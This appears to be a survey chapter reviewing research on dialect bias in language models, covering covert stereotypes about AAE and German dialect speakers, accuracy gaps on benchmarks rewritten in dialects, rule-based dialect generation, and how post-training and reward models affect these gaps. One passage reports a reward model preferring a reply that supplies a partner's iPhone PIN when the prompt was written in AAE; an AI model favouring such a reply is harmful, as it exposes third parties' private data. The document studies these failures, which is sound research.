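| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Aggression | 2.39 / 2.73 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 1.96 / 2.47 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

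All three models rated tweets in African American English less favourably than their Standard American English (SAE) counterparts when each tweet was presented alone, and most of the gaps grew when the two versions were presented together. The gaps were measured with *Cohen's d*, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose by about 52% on average. Other versions of Llama also favoured SAE, but presenting the pair together did not consistently widen their gaps.

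Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when it saw them alone but only 11% of the pairs, so its results in the two set-ups come from different sets of tweets, and the ones it refused may have been the most offensive. Both prompts ask the model to analyse the content of a tweet, but the side-by-side prompt labels the ratings "Person 1" and "Person 2". These labels may lead the model to judge the writer, which could widen the gaps by itself.

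One published pair of tweets shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of dialect. The AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends with "nite nite", while the SAE version adds "is", corrects the spelling and adds full stops. A model rated both tweets the same for intelligence, politeness and rudeness, but for incoherence it gave the SAE version 2 and the AAE version 5. The added "is" is the only change that involves a feature of AAE grammar, and the other corrections would have improved a text in any dialect.

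### Race or prestige?

AAE has low prestige and most of its speakers are Black, so comparing it with SAE cannot show whether a model is reacting to prestige or race. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate the two by adding two varieties from Nigeria, where nearly everyone is Black. Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and government, while Nigerian Pidgin is widely spoken but has less prestige. A model that judged speakers by race alone should mark down both Nigerian varieties, while one that reacted only to prestige should mark down Pidgin and AAE but not Nigerian Standard English.

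*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* won a best paper award at a 2026 conference on AI and ethics. The title refers to a Bible story in which soldiers at a river crossing killed the men who could not pronounce "shibboleth". For *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed the study's two researchers, who chose housing because landlords have a long record of judging callers by their voices. In US experiments where people telephoned about advertised flats, landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income.

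Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in the four varieties, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They measured how strongly ten open-weight models associated the speaker, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" and "shady". From more than half a million scores, they concluded that the models attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

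The design improves on a comparison of two dialects, but it varies more than race and prestige, because Nigerian varieties also mark a speaker as foreign to an American reader. Short sentences in Nigerian Standard English can also look almost the same as SAE, so a model may treat speakers of the two equally because it has not detected a difference. Abdullah told Smith that this kind of bias lies in the probabilities of words and that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss it. Törnberg's results suggest otherwise, at least for AAE, since plain yes-or-no questions revealed it.

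Speech allows a stricter test because two speakers can use the same words. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, describes a University of Washington study in which Google's and OpenAI's models gave Americans and Britons better interview and test scores than people from China and Nigeria. All of them read the same script, which rules out spelling, grammar and word choice as causes. But unlike in Lambert's work, where each bilingual speaker recorded both versions, different people read the script, so pace, fluency or sound quality may have differed along with accent. A gap may also be partly intended in a test that grades pronunciation, but it would be much harder to justify in a job interview, where the content of the answer should matter most.

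### German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested whether such prejudice extends to dialects that have no connection with race. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. The team took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Wikipedia articles suit this purpose better than tweets because people normally write them with some care.

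One study tested ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 Mini, on six traits that Germans commonly attribute to dialect speakers. Five are neutral or unflattering (careless, closed-minded, rural, temperamental, uneducated) and one is positive (friendly). For each trait, the models read descriptions of a dialect writer and another writer, then assigned each of ten adjectives to one of them. Five adjectives described the trait and five its opposite. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that describe the trait, plus the share of the other writer's adjectives that describe its opposite, minus one. If the dialect writer gets four of the five words for "uneducated" and one for "educated", and the other writer gets the rest, the score is $4/5 + 4/5 - 1 = 0.6$. Random choices would average zero, and a score of 1 means every adjective was assigned according to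 the stereotype.

The models also had to make decisions, such as which writer should apply for work as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist. Each stereotypical decision counted as 1 and each opposite decision as −1.

All ten models showed significant bias against dialect speakers in the adjective task, and they made stereotypical decisions for all six traits. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently gave dialect speakers the jobs that need less education. In the adjective task, the models also reversed the one positive stereotype by linking dialect speakers with unfriendliness. This association is hard to explain as a copy of German opinion, since surveys have found that Germans consider Bavarian and Saxon friendlier than the standard language.

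Not all of the traits measure prejudice. Dialects are more common outside the cities, so a model that places the dialect speaker in a house near open fields may be making a reasonable guess. The adjective task also forces the model to assign every word to one writer or the other, so even a very slight preference produces a high score if it is consistent.

### Naming the race and naming the dialect

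Bui's team gave the models either a passage in dialect with its translation or only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The label produced more bias than the passage. Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which tweet was in AAE could make its ratings worse. But when Hofmann's team named the person's race, the models became complimentary. All three teams told the model which group the person belonged to, but their prompts were otherwise quite different.

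| Study | What the prompt names | Does it include dialect text? | One person or two? | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | race | no | one | mostly positive adjectives |
| Bui and colleagues | dialect | no | two | more bias than with text alone |
| Kondapally and colleagues | dialect | yes | one | little change, or less bias in two of three models |
| Kondapally and colleagues | dialect | yes | two | more bias in two of three models |

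The clash most likely arises because insults to a racial group are more obviously offensive than insults to a way of speaking. Developers work hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, and anyone can check whether they have succeeded by asking a model about Black people. Much ordinary writing, meanwhile, treats dialect as uneducated. Post-training could therefore suppress racial insults and leave prejudice against dialect almost untouched.

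Törnberg found evidence that fits this account in a separate experiment, in which the models read biographies that differed only in the person's first name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average. The same models rated writers of AAE as 31 points less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have focused on discrimination by name, which is easy to audit, and overcorrected for it. The correction seems narrow, since 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

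Comparison is another likely cause. Bui's team always presented two writers, and in Kondapally's experiments the dialect label increased bias mainly when the model saw both tweets. Kondapally's team writes in its discussion that naming the dialect intensified bias in all models and for all traits, but its results for single tweets do not support that. A model that rates two people together may base its ratings on differences between them, and a dialect label adds one.

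A label may also identify a dialect that the model had not recognised. Models often misidentified varieties of English in Oh's tests, and they were probably trained on much less Alemannic or Low German than Irish English. If a model does not recognise a passage as dialect, its bias against dialect speakers will not affect its judgement until the prompt names the dialect.

Nobody has yet separated these causes. An experiment could do so by using the same models and texts while varying whether the prompt names the race, the dialect or neither, and whether it presents one person or two. Until someone runs that experiment, a model's reassuring answer to a question about Black people is weak evidence of how it will treat someone who writes in AAE, and a bad answer about dialect doesn't show that it would be equally harsh when a prompt names a race. Researchers are also extending the comparison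 to other languages. Oldenhof and colleagues, for example, examine both implicit and explicit attitudes towards Straattaal, a street language that young people of many backgrounds use in Dutch cities.

### From experiments to decisions

None of these experiments observed a working system that decides who gets a job, a flat or a prison sentence. In the simulated murder trials, a tweet was the only evidence, which would not happen in a real court. A real application also contains qualifications, references and experience, which might outweigh the effect of dialect or leave it intact. The experiments deliberately excluded this information, so they can't show which would happen.

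Many AAE speakers switch to SAE for cover letters, so software that processes only cover letters would rarely receive text in AAE. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some employers use software to analyse applicants' social media posts, where dialect is much more common. Dialect can also reach hiring software through recorded interviews, because an accent is harder to change than the wording of a letter.

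Most of the comparisons don't include human judges. Törnberg shows that models rate AAE writers as less hireable but does not show whether recruiters would rate them higher, and studies of people give little reason to expect that they would. The models' bias still matters, because one model can apply the same prejudice to thousands of applicants. But whether a company's decisions become more or less fair when it adopts a model depends on how its staff decided before.

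The experiments most closely resemble real use in text labelling. When a researcher asks a model whether a post is toxic, the question is almost the same as in Törnberg's experiment, and the answer goes directly into the data. A social media company that used such labels to remove posts would remove more harmless messages by AAE speakers. Hiring and housing involve more steps between the model's rating and the outcome, including people who can overrule it. Kondapally and colleagues say that their results do not translate directly into such decisions. To measure the harm there, outside researchers would need records of what companies' systems recommended and what happened to the applicants, or permission to submit matched applications to those systems.

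## The same task in two dialects

A model's judgments of dialect speakers are a poor guide to how well it answers their questions. To measure its accuracy, researchers ask it the same questions in the standard variety and in a dialect. Both versions have the same correct answers, so the result is the difference in accuracy between them.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in SAE and in AAE. It gets 700 right in both versions, 50 only in SAE, 20 only in AAE and 230 in neither. Its accuracy is 75% in SAE and 72% in AAE, a gap of 3 percentage points. In general, if the model gets $b$ questions right only in SAE and $c$ only in AAE, out of $n$ in total,

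$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Subtracting $c$ matters because any small change of wording can make a model change its answer, sometimes from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, checks whether $b$ exceeds $c$ by more than chance would explain.

### Reasoning problems in AAE

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built such a test, ReDial, in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They took 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks, and 13 AAE speakers rewrote them in natural-sounding AAE while keeping every number, condition and technical detail. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming questions. The writers edited one another's work, and people who do not speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information.

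The questions cover programming, mathematics, logic and planning. A planning problem lists the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come before others. The model has to work out the total time when some steps can overlap.

All 13 models did worse in AAE, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the smaller Llama 3. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The table shows seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step.

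| Model | SAE (%) | AAE (%) | Gap | Gap with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from one task. Its accuracy on planning fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for about 9 of the 11.6 points, while its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed (93.3% and 93.0%). With the step-by-step prompt, the planning gap shrank from 47 points to 10. The same prompt widened GPT-4's overall gap, so it is not a dependable fix. (The published tables seem to have the headings for mathematics and logic the wrong way round, since the overall scores add up only if the two are exchanged.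 The figures here follow the corrected order.)

Lin and colleagues also told models to restate each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised accuracy on both versions, but models were still less accurate in AAE with the extra step than in SAE without it. The answers also became longer and therefore more expensive.

### Do stronger models have smaller gaps?

Yang repeated the test in 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5.5. The questions differ slightly because Yang rebuilt them from the original benchmarks, removed duplicates and repaired mistakes. One ReDial question, for example, had "newman conway python_function" instead of "newman conway sequence". Yang also made the planning problems harder by requiring answers in seconds. The table shows accuracy with step-by-step reasoning. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many more wrong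 answers each model gave in AAE than in SAE.

| Model | SAE (%) | AAE (%) | Gap | Increase in wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (larger) | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 35 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 12 |
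| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 13 |

More accurate models do not reliably have smaller gaps. The three best lose 3.1 to 4.4 points in AAE, more than Qwen 3 8B or Gemma 3 27B. Their errors also increase by the largest proportion, with GPT-5.5 making about a third more mistakes in AAE than in SAE and the larger Qwen over half more. A gap in points can also be small because the model already scores low in SAE. Gemma 3 12B solves only 3.1% of the planning problems in SAE, so its score can drop by at most 3.1 points in AAE.

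None of the eight models has a gap near GPT-4o's 11.6 points, but o1's gap was already only 2.6 points in 2024. Models that reason at length before answering seem to avoid the worst failures without closing the gap. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better.

For GPT-5.5, the gap means about 37 more wrong answers in 1,200 questions. A person who gave it ten such problems a day in AAE would get an extra wrong answer about every three days. Many everyday requests are easier than these problems, and a user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. But people often ask for help with a calculation because they can't do it themselves, so they may not notice a wrong answer.

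### Dialect or unfamiliar wording?

To test whether models simply do worse on any unusual text, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE questions until they were harder for the models to predict than the AAE versions. Without the errors, Llama 3.1 70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the SAE questions and 17.5 on the AAE ones. The larger models still solved more of the misspelled SAE questions than of the AAE questions with similar perplexity.

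Yang found the same with nine small open models. Rewriting the problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. The small drop from translation is surprising, because the languages included Khmer and Yoruba, which small models usually handle badly. Perhaps these models solved so few of the problems in any language that translation could not lower their accuracy much. If so, these results are a poor guide to which changes would lower stronger models' accuracy most.

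Some errors look like misunderstandings of AAE. One programming question includes the instruction "you gon' write a python function, python_function", which gives the name the function must have. GPT-4o took the sentence as a general statement and did not use the name. Other rewrites replaced technical wording with everyday phrases, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". Lin and colleagues count such phrases among the conversational norms of AAE, and they may well be, but "wrap it up" is also less precise than "encode", and a programmer might find it unclear in any dialect.

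As a further control, researchers could ask SAE speakers to rewrite the same questions in their own informal words, then compare that version with both the original and the AAE one. This would also remove any advantage models gain from having memorised the original benchmark questions. Adding typing errors is a weaker control because it leaves most of a memorised sentence intact.

### Making a dialect by rule

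Having speakers rewrite text is slow and expensive, so many researchers generate dialect text with a program. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents the program Yang used to convert SAE passages, which has 189 rules and covers 50 varieties of English. The rules come from eWAVE, an online atlas in which 87 linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in each variety. The program applies an obligatory feature wherever a sentence allows it, a fairly common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30%.

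One rule produces a passive found in colloquial Singapore English. Take "John was scolded by his boss". The program first analyses the grammar and finds the verb ("scolded"), the person affected ("John") and the person who acts ("his boss"). It then builds the new sentence in order:

| Step | Sentence so far |
|---|---|
| Take the person affected | John |
| Add "give" | John give |
| Add the person who acts | John give his boss |
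| Add the verb in its basic form | John give his boss scold |

The meaning stays the same, so a question containing the sentence keeps its correct answer. The program does not change vocabulary, because Ziems and colleagues could not find systematic rules for changing it.

Seventy-two speakers of ten varieties marked mistakes in about 19,000 converted sentences. Of the 92 rules tested, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and all were right at least 81% of the time. Whole questions were right less often. Speakers accepted 83% of the converted questions in Chicano English and only 66% of those in Indian English, where the program makes more changes. If each change is right 95% of the time, a question with eight changes is entirely right only 66% of the time. Only one of the 72 speakers spoke AAE, so the check of that dialect was limited.

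### Six dialects and three benchmarks

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the program to convert about 35,000 questions into six dialects, far more than speakers could have rewritten. It turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying" for AAE by dropping "is" and adding "be" to mark a habit. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). The table shows the change in GPT-4o mini's accuracy across all questions, in percentage points.

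| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (accuracy, %) | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano English | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Appalachian English | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Southern English | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| AAE | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The other two models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, lost up to 5.6 points. These losses are much smaller than the reduction of "up to 20%" in Pan and colleagues' summary. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in SAE. On those questions, a new wording can only lower the score. In the notation above, the figure includes $b$ but not $c$.

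The share of correct answers a model loses in another dialect can be misleading. Of the MMLU questions Gemma 2B answered correctly in SAE, it missed 21.6% in Singaporean English. Its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Most MMLU questions offer four options, so a model that scores 34% is guessing much of the time, and many of its answers will change with any new wording.

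A clearer advantage of rules is that researchers can apply them one at a time. Pan and colleagues found that three rules caused much of the performance loss: using "it" for "there" ("is it a difference between…"), leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss. If this finding holds, developers could concentrate on a few features that several dialects share.

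But the result for "y'all" may come partly from bad conversions. When the program turned "can you drive with a beer in texas" into "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", GPT-4o mini changed its answer from no to yes. "Y'all" normally addresses more than one person, while "you" in the original means people in general. Another conversion began "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval", although it was addressed to one student.

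### How realistic is rule-made dialect?

Critics argue that an atlas is a poor guide for writing in a dialect. It records which features exist in a variety, mostly from interviews, but not when a speaker would write them. Ratings that Oh and colleagues collected from linguists matched the atlas's only 34% of the time. Some rules are also too broad. The rule for plural "you" allows "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", so a program may write "y'all" for speakers who say "youse".

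Oh and colleagues also compared their text with that of Trans-EnV, a method in which a language model applies the atlas's rules. One Irish example from Trans-EnV contained "Thou have any tips", which Irish reviewers called archaic, and kept the American "linen closet" where Oh and colleagues wrote "hot press". Native speakers of six varieties preferred Oh and colleagues' text about 99% of the time. Some of Trans-EnV's faults come from the language model and not the atlas, so the result does not apply directly to Multi-VALUE, which uses no language model.

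*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that rules are a better way to convert text into a dialect automatically than language models, which exaggerate dialect and reproduce outsiders' imitations of it. Speakers have checked the rule-based Multi-VALUE, though the paper acknowledges that it is imperfect. *EnDive* (2025) instead used GPT-4o to rewrite questions from 12 benchmarks. On BoolQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.8% in SAE to 88.3% in AAE, but GPT-4o mini scored higher on mathematics problems in Indian English (92.1%) than in SAE (88.9%). A rewriting model may sometimes make a question clearer, so a change in score may not be due to dialect alone.

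Compared with text written or corrected by speakers, rule-made dialect text has overstated models' losses in one study and understated them in another. Ziems and colleagues used rules to convert reading comprehension questions into Indian English, then had speakers correct them. BERT, trained on SAE, scored 77.2 on the SAE questions, 72.3 on the corrected ones and 70.8 on the uncorrected ones, so the uncorrected text overstated the loss by about a third. But when Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAE features to the SAE questions in ReDial, models lost less accuracy than on the speakers' rewrites, even when the rules added as many features as possible.

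The two results are compatible because the human texts were produced differently. Speakers in the first study only removed or repaired the program's changes. In ReDial, speakers rewrote each question from scratch in their own phrases, many of which no set of rules covers. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found a similar limit for another rule-based generator. Even when it made every replacement it could, its output was less dialectal than real text because its list of regional forms was too short. Rule-generated dialect can therefore contain too much unusual grammar and too few of the dialect's other features.

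This makes a rule-made test imprecise. It can show that a model does poorly on a certain construction, and it can rank models by how well they handle the dialect. Its estimate of the size of the loss is less reliable and could be too high or too low. Using such text for training raises other problems. When *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for using the atlas's features, the method that optimized most strongly for the reward did not produce the text that readers found most dialectal.

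### Spanish and Basque

In *Lost in Variation?*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025) tested models on Spanish and Basque sentences that speakers had rewritten in their own varieties. In the task, *natural language inference*, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "Ana has never owned a car" contradicts "Ana sold her car". The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 621 sentence pairs from standard Basque into Spanish, then checked the translations by hand. Six people adapted the Spanish sentences to the varieties of Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife, and twelve adapted the Basque ones to three dialects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best prompt for the standard version.

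| Language and model | Standard | Varieties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 | 75.5 | 1.8 |
| Spanish, Gemma 2 27B | 77.0 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| Basque, Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7 | 49.2 | 11.5 |
| Basque, Gemma 2 27B | 68.3 | 61.5 | 6.8 |

The Spanish gap may be even smaller, because some people wrote more than one version of a sentence, which gave the set of varieties 666 pairs instead of 621. Without the repeats, Llama gets 479 of 621 right on the varieties (77.1%), compared with 480 on the standard version. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that the models' losses are highly significant in both languages, but a difference of one answer would not be significant on any sensible test. The Basque gap remains after the same correction, with Gemma at 60.4%.

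Judging from the scores, Llama got only about 24 of the 45 repeated pairs right. Many were second versions that spelled a word as it is pronounced, such as *digamo* or *digamoj* for *digamos* (let's say). These spellings may have lowered the score, but some of the underlying questions may also have been harder.

Spelling may also explain differences between the varieties. XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model, did best on sentences by the writers from Ecuador and Uruguay, who changed words and verb forms but kept standard spelling. It did worse on those from Cuba, Andalusia and Tenerife, where the writers often spelled words as they sound, such as *mihma* for *misma* (same) and *fuersa* for *fuerza* (strength). The ranking of places is weak evidence because each variety had only one or two writers, but the effect of spelling is plausible, since models predict respelled words poorly.

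Basque dialects differ more from their standard, which dates only from 1968, than Spanish dialects do from theirs, and models have far less Basque text to learn from. Some of the Spanish writers found it hard to add any regional features to the sentences. People in Havana or Seville normally write in standard spelling, so a model would probably handle most of their messages better than these respelled test sentences.

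## Models before and after human feedback

Most of the models in the accuracy tests had already gone through post-training, so their scores reflect both what they learned from web text and what developers taught them afterwards. Researchers separate the two by comparing a model before and after post-training, or by testing the reward models that developers use in post-training. Post-training could reduce dialect bias, hide it or add to it, and the evidence so far suggests that the effect depends on the kind of bias.

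### How a reward model shapes a chatbot

A reward model gives each reply a score $r$. Developers train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which of two replies to the same prompt people will choose:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

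Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula. If a reward model added five points to every reply to a prompt, the predicted choices would stay the same. A reward model therefore affects a chatbot's dialect mainly by scoring replies to the same prompt differently. If it scores an AAE reply half a point below the same reply in SAE, the predicted preference for SAE is 62%, and training would push the chatbot towards SAE. A reward model can also do harm by scoring the worse of two answers higher when the text is in AAE.

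Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, making the preferred replies more probable relative to the rejected ones. With either method, developers usually begin with supervised training on example answers.

### Model size and human feedback

In the matched-guise experiments, the top adjectives for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, were all positive when the prompt named the race and all negative for AAE text. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether model size or human feedback could explain this contrast.

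Every model version except GPT-4 fell into one of four size classes, with boundaries at 150 million, 350 million and 10 billion parameters. Larger models predicted African American English (AAE) better and had weaker stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named the race, but they had stronger stereotypes about AAE speakers. One plausible reason is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can link the dialect to anything.

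The trend is less certain for the largest class of models, because it contains only GPT-3.5, which was also trained with human feedback. The smaller classes mix GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were trained on different text. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that increasing model size alone removes the prejudice.

To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI trained without it. The table gives the favourability of the top five adjectives, on the scale from −2 to 2, and the strength of the 1933 stereotypes.

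| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability, AAE text | −1.146 | −1.029 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 |

(The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint by Hofmann and colleagues has −0.221, which fits the reported significance test.)

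When the prompt named the race, GPT-3's top adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive. For text in African American English (AAE), GPT-3's top adjectives were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were about as unflattering. Neither change in the AAE rows of the table is statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap in favourability more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, but only because the overt stereotypes became more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison does not establish. The figures are most consistent with human feedback leaving covert prejudice roughly unchanged.

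The two models differ in more than human feedback, although the researchers treat the comparison as isolating its effect. OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a later base model trained on large amounts of code, and also gave it supervised training on instructions. Any of these changes could have affected the adjectives. Because the test compares only one model of each kind, it can show that the difference holds across prompts, but not that human feedback caused it.

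### Preference training on a single base model

A cleaner method is to train one base model oneself. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B in *Aligning to What?* (2025). They tried three training methods, including DPO, on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless replies, then repeated the matched-guise tests.

Before human feedback training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. This pattern remained after training with each of the three methods. Covert bias also did not change meaningfully when the researchers ran DPO on Mistral 7B, ran it on Llama 3 for three times as long, or used two other sets of preference data. When the AAE and SAE tweets had different meanings, almost every model also associated less prestigious jobs more strongly with AAE.

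The overt associations changed more, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but when the prompt named the race, the top adjectives for African Americans were still unfavourable on average. So human feedback does not always produce the praise found in GPT-3.5. That praise probably depends on the data and on how much of it a company uses.

Barnhart and colleagues also found that a supervised stage before DPO made the associations harder to change. The average association of the adjectives with AAE on the paired tweets rose by 0.175 with DPO alone, and by 0.053 when the model had first learned from 100,000 example answers. Companies normally include a supervised stage, so the smaller figure is closer to practice. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over all adjectives, and the average can rise even if the adjectives most strongly associated with AAE stay the same. The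 pattern across favourable and unfavourable adjectives is therefore better evidence than the size of the average change.

The researchers also tested whether preference data in AAE would help. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate the data into AAE, then trained one copy of Llama 3 on the translation alone and another on an even mix of translated and original data. The covert associations again kept their overall pattern. On the paired tweets, the average association of the adjectives with AAE rose by 0.157 with the AAE data, 0.106 with the mix and 0.175 with the original data, so the change did not follow the share of AAE. On the unrelated tweets, the change increased with the share of AAE, from −0.026 with the original data to 0.143 with the mix and 0.257 with the AAE data. Barnhart and colleagues suggest that longer training on AAE might shift the associations further.

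### Gaps that grew after post-training

In all five model families that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, the extra loss on British spellings was larger in the post-trained model than in the base model. The table shows this gap in nats per token and how many times as probable the American version of a six-token sentence is as the British version at that gap.

| Family | Gap before | Gap after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
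|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 0.264 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 0.400 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 0.340 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 | 6.2 | 12.4 |

The increase ranges from about 10% for Ministral to 90% for StableLM. American forms make up 76% of the regional words in public post-training datasets, which could explain the increase. But post-training may also make a model more confident in whatever it already found more probable. If so, the gap would also grow between two equally American synonyms, so testing such pairs could distinguish the two explanations. Nayeem and Rafiei say that their comparison does not isolate a cause, since the procedures and data differ between model families.

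The larger gap may hardly show in a chatbot's writing. A program that always picks the most probable word will write "color" whether that spelling is three or twelve times as probable as "colour". The ratio matters more when the program picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, or when a British context has to outweigh the preference for American spelling.

Post-training can improve a model's understanding of every dialect while widening the gap between dialects. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested whether models could guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between the groups. After post-training,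 the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

Most of the change came in the supervised stage, and the preference training that followed made much less difference. In one version of Mistral 7B, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers, so the Americans gained almost twice as much as the Indians.

Post-training probably did not create the whole gap. The base models were nearly always wrong, which left little room for a difference between groups, so they may have understood Indian English less well without the test detecting it. The transcripts also come from different conversations, and some players may have given better hints than others.

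### Two tests of reward models

If reward models score AAE lower, preference training could pass that on to chatbots. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that can score replies, some trained with DPO. They took 1,843 examples from a benchmark for reward models, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. A program converted all three into AAE using ten grammar rules and then ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation.

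Every model chose the better reply less often in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model's accuracy fell from 88% to 83%, so it made about 40% more wrong choices. Another model correctly preferred a refusal to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the reply that supplied a PIN.

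All 17 models also scored SAE replies higher than their AAE versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. SAE replies still scored higher when the prompt was in AAE. This would steer a chatbot towards answering AAE speakers in SAE, which the studies of imitation found many of them may want. That is much easier to defend than choosing a worse answer because the text is in AAE.

Yang obtained a less consistent result with ten other reward models, which scored the same correct answers to the reasoning problems in SAE and AAE. Eight models gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but five of them scored the answer higher after the SAE question and three after the AAE one. Across tasks, average scores were higher with SAE for programming and with AAE for logic and planning, and did not differ significantly for mathematics. All these effects were small.

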